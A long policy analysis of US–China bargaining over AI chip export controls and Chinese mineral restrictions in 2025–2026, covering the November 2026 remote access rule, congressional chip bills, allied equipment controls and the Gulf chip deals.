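A foreign data centre that rents chips to a Chinese customer can cut off access at once. The remote access rule therefore gives Washington a way to reduce the computing power Chinese companies already use, which a ban on new sales cannot do.

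Over several years the advantage probably moves to the United States. Refining gallium or rare earths is difficult and often dirty work, but the methods are well known, and a government willing to pay above the market price can get plants built. Huawei has to catch up with chips that keep improving, and it depends on chipmaking machines and memory that other American controls restrict. Both countries' restrictions weaken with use. The 2025 mineral shortages gave American companies a reason to find other suppliers, and the American software controls led Beijing to put more money into Chinese software suppliers.

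A US government advisory of 30 November 2026 warned companies that Beijing wants to stop them from diversifying their supply chains, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. China's commerce ministry replied that its laws are defensive and target no particular country. The warning comes from a party to the dispute, but Beijing would have good reason to discourage diversification, since its leverage lasts only as long as other countries have nowhere else to buy.

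### The remote access rule of November 2026

According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), BIS released the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. It took effect three days later, on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Earlier controls covered the shipment of chips, and the new rule also covers how foreign data centres use them.

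Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Sites that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The control also applies to chips already in place (National Law Review, 2026). A Malaysian data centre that bought its chips to serve local banks would need permission before renting them to Alibaba above that threshold.

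The equivalence to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips follows from the TPP formula. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA comes from rounding the TPP up to 16,000. A data centre could provide about 5,000 H20s before reaching the threshold, but only about 210 of the newer B300s.

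These numbers are small for a leading AI developer, but not trivial. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 750 chips. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold and still rent enough chips to repeat a leading training run from two years earlier, but the largest runs of 2026 need far more. It could also rent chips at several unconnected sites, which would help it serve users, but it could not easily combine them to train one model.

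The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its visitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reason, given in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption lets ByteDance and Alibaba keep some of their overseas business. It also makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same chips can train a language model.

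Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports each transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

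The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, because it gives factories fewer ways to show that these chips are not meant for data centres.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 February 2027. Operators without a licence after that date risk losing access to American chips. BIS will review applications case by case.

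The legal basis is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously told companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. It also supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. BIS now maintains that its rules have forbidden such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. If BIS is right, operators could face penalties for past business, and some may drop Chinese customers well before February. Washington will lose part of its threat if a court rejects the claim.

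The rule's stated aim is denial, and Washington named no concession that would make it withdraw the restrictions. Case-by-case licences would allow Washington to make a conditional offer, which it never did with the H200, but nothing published by 1 December suggests that American negotiators had proposed one.

### Beijing's response and the Shenzhen summit

China's commerce ministry condemned the rule on 17 November. It said Washington had departed from the consensus between the two presidents and that China would "take countermeasures" if the United States insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension of its minerals ban end on 27 November as scheduled. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

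Chinese and American analysts have offered several explanations for Beijing's calm, most of them in the Bloomberg report. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Xi also has a domestic reason to stay calm, because a party leadership congress is due in 2027.

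Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that the early announcement was a message to Trump, who had just helped to bring Jensen Huang back as Nvidia's chief executive. But Wilder thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return, so the wish to send a message would explain the timing of the announcement better than the decision to extend.

The rule's timetable may be another reason Beijing did not ban mineral exports in November. Data centres could keep serving their Chinese customers until February, and BIS might still license some of them. With a ban in November, Beijing would have given up the truce before its companies had felt most of the harm.

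Beijing announced new export controls on 30 November, covering certain legged robots and their parts from 29 December. The ministry cited military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), and did not mention American chip rules. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* quotes one analyst, Lian Jye Su, who sees the controls as a response to tighter access to technology among the major powers.

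China's export controls on certain robots would be an odd choice of retaliation against the United States, because they apply worldwide and largely exempt two-legged humanoid robots. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* reports that they may also hurt Chinese manufacturers, especially Unitree, which earns more than 40 percent of its revenue abroad. Kyle Chan of Brookings sees the controls as part of a wider effort to control technologies in which China leads. On that view, Beijing was preparing a licensing system it could use in later disputes, much as it already uses the one for rare earths.

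The Shenzhen summit of 19 November produced few visible trade results. The United States and China agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had already adopted in May. According to NDTV, they announced no start date for the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods that they had discussed in September. The United States had wanted more farm purchases, easier access to rare earths and the release of two detained Americans. China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026, but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and both Americans remained in detention.

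Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that strategically the United States had "gained nothing". That is too strong if he was including trade. Five days after the summit, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped to meet a pledge from May. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, described a policy of deliberate delay, saying that China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step". Fulfilling promises in stages is Schelling's remedy for weak trust, and it also leaves Beijing with something to withhold if Washington tightens its controls again.

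### Who deters whom?

Deterrence is hard to observe because when it works, nothing happens. In the year after the Busan meeting, the United States left the Affiliates Rule suspended, and the Commerce Department went months without adding a Chinese company to the Entity List. This is the best evidence that the threat of Chinese mineral restrictions deters the United States from tightening its controls. The government may have feared another rare earth shortage, but the president may instead have wanted good relations with China for other reasons.

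In November 2026 Washington restricted remote access even though the suspension of China's minerals ban was about to expire. The administration may have feared a ban less than before. It may also have thought Beijing valued the truce too much to break it, or it may have cared more about pressure from Congress after the Nvidia scandal than about China's response. Only the first explanation would mean that China's leverage had weakened.

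American threats may have restrained Beijing too, but they were not all about chips. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, roughly the level China had already accepted, and warned that it could double the rate if trade talks collapsed. China therefore had a reason to keep the truce even if it saw no way to change the chip controls. The effect of chips cannot be isolated in any round since 2024, because tariffs or other controls were always in dispute at the same time.

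The record better supports the narrower conclusion that each government has been able to make the other suspend or lift recent measures, though both can still reimpose them. China has not used minerals to get any long-standing American control on AI chips removed, and the United States has not used chip controls to make China dismantle its mineral licensing.

The deadlines in early 2027 could reveal more:

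- 10 January: The trade truce expires, along with the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 rare earth rules.
- 27 January: The suspension of China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony ends.
- 17 February: Data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold need a licence.

Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*, and analysts expect them to discuss extending the truce there. If BIS then licenses large overseas data centres for Chinese customers while China allows more rare earth exports, the two governments will probably have traded computing power for minerals. If BIS refuses the licences and China still extends its suspensions, Beijing will have shown that it values the truce more than access to rented chips. If China bans mineral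 exports and Washington then loosens its chip controls, that would be the strongest evidence yet that China can force such a concession.

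## Can Washington keep a promise about chips?

A US president can relax most chip controls without Congress, and the same president or the next one can restore them just as easily. By 4 December 2026 Congress was also close to writing some controls into law, which would prevent a president from trading them away. Beijing therefore has good reason to doubt a promise of lasting relief. Washington worries that China could stop honoring its side of a bargain at any time and keep the chips it had already received.

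### What a president can promise alone

Trump could act quickly on the H200 because he did not need Congress. BIS changed its licensing policy less than six weeks after he announced the sales.

The same freedom makes relief easy to withdraw. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* argues that customers who watched the reversals over the H20 have a strong incentive to turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose deliveries do not depend on Washington's latest deal. If so, by the time of the next offer, Beijing will have less need for the chips as well as less trust in the promise.

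A president also cannot bind a successor. In November 2026, Trump suggested that China might buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, but his term ends on 20 January 2029, so the decision would probably be his successor's.

### What Congress can impose

Congress can affect bargaining in opposite ways, depending on whether it gives the president more authority or orders him to use it. The Remote Access Security Act would give him more authority by amending the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS license remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it already does with exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

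The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee the next day, and by mid-November it had still not become law, as Outlook India reports. BIS then restricted remote access by rule, without the bill. Doubts about that rule's legal basis reduce its bargaining value, since Beijing would be unwise to make concessions for relief that a court might soon provide anyway. The bill would remove much of that uncertainty and leave the president free to grant or refuse licences.

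The AI Overwatch Act would reduce the president's freedom. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a revised text that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. The two accounts may refer to different drafts. Trump has said he would not sell Blackwell chips for two or three years anyway, so an 18-month bar would barely limit him as a negotiator. A permanent ban, however, would end his ability to offer those chips.

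Congressional leaders have agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act into the annual defence authorisation act, together with the Chip Security Act on chip tracking and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Both chambers still had to vote, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill, because he wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He said this before the news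 of Scott's approval, which should have raised the odds.

Congress has fixed an export control in law before, and it took a long time to loosen. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the defence act to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. It did not let the president relax those rules until January 2013, and it kept the ban on exports to China. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 change now regrets it. He writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He is arguing against the 2026 bills, so he has reason to stress the damage.

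A legal ban can still help an American negotiator resist Chinese requests. Schelling observed that a government bound by its legislature can refuse a demand more convincingly, because the other side knows it cannot give way. But the negotiator cannot offer to relax the ban unless the law includes a procedure for exceptions. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If Congress had reviewed a relaxation and let it stand, Beijing could be more confident that it would last, though Beijing might wait a long time for such an offer.

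### The midterm elections and the Nvidia affair

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for them from January. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. That is realistic on chips. The vote on remote access was lopsided, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a chip-tracking bill by 42 votes to 0 in March.

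Leading Democrats also object to bargaining over the controls at all. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in September that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wanted Congress to set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. The White House answered that it had put in place the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

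Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that since the elections, Trump has had less room to deliver what he promised. That applies to promises of restraint as well as promises of chips. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said Beijing regards Trump as a check on harsher voices in Washington. Trump was able to play that role in 2025, when the White House backed Nvidia's successful lobbying to remove a chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence act. A year later, three chip bills got through the same stage of negotiations with few changes. The elections cannot fully explain this difference, because Republicans still controlled both chambers and many of them supported the bills.

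The controversy over Nvidia's chief executive also weakened resistance to the bills. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after news reports that US intelligence suspected a woman close to him of spying for China. China denies the allegation. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, and Trump took credit for the decision (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Schumer said the haste showed "the need for Congress to act". Nvidia, which had long fought tighter controls, then signalled that it was open to supporting government limits on exports to American adversaries. An American offer to ease controls is easier to believe when a powerful company at home will press the government to honour it, and by December Nvidia was in a poor position to do so.

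### Which department can deliver?

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, conduct much of the negotiation with China, but the Commerce Department issues the chip licences. In November 2026 the departments disagreed openly over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies illegal exports. Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and Greer's office had wanted for months to restrict the company, but that Commerce "has the pen" (*Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, The Korea Times, 2026). Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent had confronted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the matter in the White House Situation Room.

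Days later, BIS, part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, announced the remote access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign of the split. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List. By then Lutnick had agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to a CBS report cited in Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

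Officials did not even describe the existing limit consistently. Bessent said Trump had made it clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chip above the H100. Taken literally, that would exclude the H200, which Trump had publicly approved and Commerce had licensed in the hundreds of thousands. Bessent may have meant the whole Hopper generation, which includes both chips, but Chinese officials were still left with conflicting accounts of what Washington would sell.

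Beijing could decide that only Trump's word counts, since all of these officials answer to him, but his own position was hard to read. When reporters asked on 16 November about the divisions over China, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." BIS released the remote access rule the same day. Guo told CNA that China sees an internal fight and that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". A divided government can sometimes get better terms, because opposition from one faction makes the other's offer look scarce. That works only if the faction making the offer can deliver, and the Treasury had shown in November that Commerce could not count on controlling its own rules.

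### Chips stay when a bargain ends

Suppose the United States does keep its promise and delivers the chips. Its negotiators then face the risk that China will stop its concessions, as Xi remained free to do after Busan. The two governments would keep different things if a bargain collapsed:

| What one side gives | Who gives it | What the other side keeps if the bargain ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | United States | The chips, for as long as they work |
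| Licences to rent chips abroad | United States | Models already trained, but no further computing power |
| Tariff cuts | Either | Money saved so far |
| Minerals | China | Whatever stock remains |
| Farm purchases | China | Payment for past sales |

The contrast is only partial, because neither government can recall the chips or gallium it has delivered, and either can stop future deliveries. The danger for Washington comes from delivering many chips at the start in return for concessions that China makes over months or years. If all the chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 had gone to China at once in exchange for a year of mineral licences, Beijing could have stopped the licences a week later and kept every chip. If they had gone in twelve monthly batches of about 73,000, following Schelling's remedy of small steps, Beijing could have kept only one batch without issuing the licences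 due in return.

How well this works depends on how often the exchanges take place. After receiving a batch, China has to decide whether to make the concession it owes. Doing so only buys a chance of the next batch, so China gains by continuing if

q × v > k

where q is the chance that the next batch arrives, v is its value to China and k is the cost of the concession. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch is worth 4 and the concession costs 3. China then continues only if it puts q above 75 percent.

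The doubts about Congress and the departments lower q, but frequent exchanges raise it again. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance each year that some American decision will end the arrangement. With one exchange a year, q is 70 percent, and China does better to keep the chips and stop. With monthly exchanges the chance of reaching the next one is

0.7^(1/12) ≈ 97 percent

and China does better to continue. The monthly batches are smaller, but so are the concessions, so q still has to exceed only 75 percent. Two governments that distrust each other therefore have good reason to trade in small amounts and often.

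This reasoning fails if both sides know which exchange will be the last. China has no reason to give anything in return for the final batch, so Washington has no reason to send it, and China then has no reason to give anything for the batch before it. An arrangement with a fixed end, such as the end of Trump's term, is therefore weaker than one that either side expects to renew.

The short renewals of late 2026 already work somewhat like stages. The truce and China's suspension of its minerals ban were each extended by only about two months, so each government soon had another chance to withdraw. But even small exchanges can stall over who goes first. In mid-November, the governments had still not finalised their tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. According to Guo, China wants lower American tariffs on its consumer goods before it commits to the further farm purchases that Trump wants.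 Guo asked how the two sides could discuss a broader deal if they could not deliver on such a small one. Irreversibility cannot explain this delay, because tariff cuts are easy to reverse.

### Does bargaining discredit the controls?

Some critics argue that trading a security control does harm even when the terms are good. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) made this case soon after the agreement on H20 revenue. If exporting a chip poses an unacceptable security risk, a 15 percent payment does not reduce it, so the government should be "all-in or all-out". Once one company pays for an exemption, others in strategic industries may expect to do the same. Allies that gave up sales because Washington told them the danger was serious may also be harder to persuade next time.

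Relaxing a control for revenue also makes it harder to defend legally as a security measure, as the Export Control Reform Act may require. China challenged the 2022 chip controls at the World Trade Organization, and the United States answered that national security was not a matter for trade judges. The legal risk is limited in practice, because the organisation has had no working appeals body since 2019 and American courts rarely overrule a president on national security. Congress has been quicker to react. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, asked whether "political considerations are improperly influencing policy decisions" on chip exports, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Commerce has the pen’*.

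Bargaining may also invite further demands. Just Security argues that Xi left Busan knowing that American security controls were up for negotiation "if the price is right", and a government that has seen one control traded away can be expected to ask about others. So far there is little public evidence of such demands. Greer ruled out talks on national security controls before the September 2026 summit, but China still took part and agreed to other things. Two months later Washington tightened the controls. The damage to Congress's trust in the president is clearer, and it has led lawmakers to make the controls stricter and harder to trade.

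Supporters of bargaining can reply that if Washington would withhold advanced chips whatever China did, Beijing would have no reason to change its conduct and would do best to work on replacements. The critics partly concede this. Chatham House complains that neither Biden nor Trump explained how large a US lead would be secure enough for Washington to relax its restrictions. Just Security says the instinct to use chip access as leverage "isn't wrong", but objects to turning the supply on and off over soybean purchases.

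The reply is right about leverage, but it does not justify every trade. If the United States relaxes a control because the buyer has reduced the danger, as G42 reportedly did by removing its Huawei equipment, the security argument for the controls still holds. Taking a share of Nvidia's revenue does not reduce the danger. Rare earths for American arms manufacturers are an intermediate case, because they would strengthen the United States without changing what China could do with the chips. The Chinese concessions that would best protect the controls' credibility are limits on military use, but Beijing is unlikely to grant them and American inspectors would struggle to check them.

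## How do allies and third countries respond?

Most governments outside China have gone along with the American chip controls, and some have made concessions to get more chips. The controls depend on the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which supply machines, chips or memory that China cannot soon replace. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which want to buy large numbers of chips, provide the best evidence that access to chips can win concessions. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil came under new licence requirements in November 2026 because Washington feared chips would pass through them to China. None of the five has retaliated, and there is little sign so far that American pressure has led governments to buy Chinese chips instead.

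### What the suppliers contribute

Banning sales of American chipmaking machines to China achieves little if Chinese factories can buy equivalents elsewhere. Each of the four main supplier countries controls something different, and the export controls have affected their companies in different ways.

| Supplier | What China needs from it | Effect on its companies |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | ASML cannot sell its most advanced machines to China |
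| Japan | Tokyo Electron's deposition and etching tools, Nikon's lithography machines | Exporters have needed licences for 23 types of equipment since 2023 |
| Taiwan | TSMC's advanced chip manufacturing | TSMC lost Huawei as a customer in 2020 |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix | Both lost memory sales to China and need yearly American approval to equip their Chinese factories |

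The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of chipmaking machines under their own laws in 2023, after months of American persuasion. With Taiwan and South Korea, Washington relied more on the foreign direct product rule, which it extended to South Korean memory chips in December 2024. An ally's own controls are more durable because its customs officers enforce them. The American rule is quicker to impose but gives the ally little reason to look for violations.

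The losses have been uneven. Huawei provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers soon took up the capacity it had used. Samsung and SK Hynix are more exposed because they make much of their memory in Chinese factories that use American equipment. The November 2026 rule requires chip manufacturers to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight point out that designers headquartered in Israel, a close American partner, cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they are already approved.

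Maintenance is the largest gap in the allies' controls. Lithography and etching machines need spare parts and regular adjustment, so a factory that loses its service engineers gradually loses output. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to. American companies therefore give up business that their foreign competitors keep. The allies, in turn, object that Washington asks ASML to give up Chinese customers while it licenses Nvidia to sell the H200 in China.

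### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make the allies close that gap. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, argued that China uses American and allied equipment to modernise its military, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

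Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main restrictions. The first would ban selling any buyer in China immersion lithography machines, which print circuits through a thin layer of water. SMIC uses these machines to make its most advanced chips, and China has no domestic equivalent that can support large-scale production. The second would apply a presumption of denial to new machines, servicing and spare parts for all factories and affiliates of five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the chip manufacturer Hua Hong.

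The Commerce Department would have 150 days to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equivalent controls. If they refused, the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines. The threat is serious for ASML, which depends on American components and makes its machines' light sources in San Diego.

The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and congressional leaders then agreed to include it, along with other chip measures, in the annual defence act. 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), citing Digitimes, reported on 25 November that the text could still change. If both chambers passed the act and Trump signed it in late December, the allies' 150-day deadline would fall in late May 2027. It would fall about two months later if the 150 days began only after the 60 days agencies have to identify the equipment and factories the bill covers.

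The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act, arguing that each country should decide its own export controls. Dutch members of parliament back the government, and some want European measures to protect companies such as ASML. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

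ASML also argues that a ban would speed up China's development of its own machines. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its argument deserves some weight because the American software controls of 2025 had a similar effect. However, China was already spending heavily on chipmaking equipment before the bill, so a ban may add less to that effort than ASML suggests. Chinese factories would lose the machines and the maintenance long before they could benefit from any faster domestic development.

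The bill would have mixed effects on American bargaining power. It would require the executive branch to keep existing equipment controls, so no president could trade them away without Congress. That would reassure allies who fear giving up sales for a control that Washington later abandons. It would also help keep Huawei behind, so American AI chips would remain worth bargaining over for longer. But allies who adopt controls under threat may do only what the law demands, and the United States would still need them to share intelligence and catch violations.

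### Selling access by tier

Supplier countries can weaken the controls by refusing to cooperate. Countries that only buy chips have much less power, because no other producer offers chips as good as Nvidia's in similar numbers. The United States tried to use this advantage worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers.

The United States and 18 allies, including the four suppliers, were in the top tier and could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and remained largely shut out. The middle tier held most other countries, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel and all five of the countries that came under licences in November 2026. Each could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027. At the H100's TPP of about 15,832, that was

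790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900

H100s, or about 14,000 of the newer B300s.

A middle-tier country could get more chips by meeting American conditions. Its government could double the country's chip cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. One of its companies could also buy up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents outside the cap if its data centres passed an American security review. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s were exempt from the cap, so universities and small companies could mostly avoid the system.

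BIS published these conditions in advance, and they were closely tied to the purpose of the controls. But the rule treated friendly governments as untrustworthy until they proved otherwise, and the American chip industry disliked it. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to global restrictions and "onerous licensing requirements" in its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025).

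The rule was never properly tested. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, so no government had to choose between accepting the conditions and staying under the cap.

Washington returned to the idea in a draft, reported by the press in March 2026, that tied very large chip purchases to talks with the buyer's government. The draft would have concentrated bargaining on the few buyers with the most to gain. It would also have been less predictable than the tiers, because each government would have had to negotiate its own terms.

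The November 2026 rule repealed the Diffusion Rule. It dropped the draft's link between large purchases and government talks but kept some leverage over governments. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it considers the country's export controls and its cooperation with the United States, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). A company's chances of obtaining chips therefore depend partly on what its government does.

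### The Gulf deals

Most of the conditions for US leverage hold in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both have money and energy for large data centres, and both governments want an AI industry that can outlast their income from oil. Neither can make the chips it needs, and Huawei cannot supply enough of them. They are much less able than China to retaliate by withholding something that American factories need, and they depend on the United States for military support.

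The first bargain was with G42, which reportedly gave up its Chinese holdings and Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, under security assurances that the American and Emirati governments supported. G42 had to act before it received most of the benefit, so the case shows what a conditional offer can achieve.

The 2025 deals were much larger, and the United States asked for more money in return. During Trump's visit in May, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Press reports described a preliminary understanding that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as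 those at home. They also promised to align their security rules with American ones.

The licences that followed covered fewer chips than the reported understanding. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year reported in the press. Microsoft separately said it had licences to ship chips with the computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to its Emirati data centres.

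Even so, G42 did well compared with the Diffusion Rule's basic terms. At about 55,000 TPP a chip, its 35,000 chips come to

35,000 × 55,000 = 1.925 billion TPP

which is 2.4 times the standard cap for a whole country and more than the doubled cap for a government that signed an agreement. The rule's security review could have allowed G42 more still, but only after American officials had approved its data centres. Bargaining government by government therefore gave the Emirates more chips than the basic tiers would have, and gave the United States an investment pledge that the tiers did not include.

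| Promise | Record | How Washington can check it |
|---|---|---|
| G42 removes Huawei equipment | Reportedly kept | Inspectors and Microsoft staff can look for the equipment |
| G42 sells its stakes in Chinese companies | Reportedly kept | Ownership records help, but a seller can pass shares to a related owner |
| G42 and Humain prevent diversion of chips | Ongoing licence condition | Inspections and reports to BIS, which keeps licensing data confidential |
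| The Emirates match data centres at home with investment in the United States | Reported plans and some investment | Finished buildings are visible, but few outsiders can tell what the funds would have built anyway |

The promises about Huawei equipment and diversion are the most useful for security, and inspectors can verify them on site. The investment promises are harder to judge. The Emirates pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, and $140 billion a year is roughly a quarter of the country's annual economic output. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion the day before the Commerce Department announced the chip licences. The timing suggests a connection, but Gulf funds already invested heavily in the United States, so much of this money might have come without any chips. Both pledges cover many industries besides AI.

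Washington has kept control over later deliveries. Most shipments to the Emirates need a licence under the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also restores earlier requirements for groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia. Both governments will want newer chips every year or two, so they have a continuing reason to honour their security promises.

The Gulf record is good evidence that the US can win concessions by easing chip controls, but it does not show that the same method would work on China. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers to get better American ones, which also strengthened its government's main alliance. Beijing would have to give up part of its plan for self-reliance and depend on a rival.

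### How the five licensed countries reacted

The November 2026 rule imposed restrictions and left the terms for easing them to be settled later. Besides the licence requirement, countries risk a lower ranking in the American export control system if their governments tolerate evasion, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). The commerce secretary can also add countries to the list, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. Unlisted countries with growing data centre industries therefore have a reason to tighten their own checks.

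**Singapore** offered the most detailed cooperation. On 17 November its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the government could help American officials check how companies used their chips, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported global revenue in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Most were shipped directly to buyers elsewhere. Wong said the government knows exactly where the chips in Singapore's own data centres are, but that does not cover the much larger number that companies bill through Singapore and ship to other countries.

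A week later he limited this help, saying that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but was trying to "work out a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He also said that Singapore had asked for information about Megaspeed and that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, says that the American server maker Supermicro had given investigators very little support. Washington is therefore partly responsible for the weak enforcement it complains about.

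Teo and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, agreed on 17 November to work on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). The talks could lead to a deal that trades inspections for licences, but neither side has published terms.

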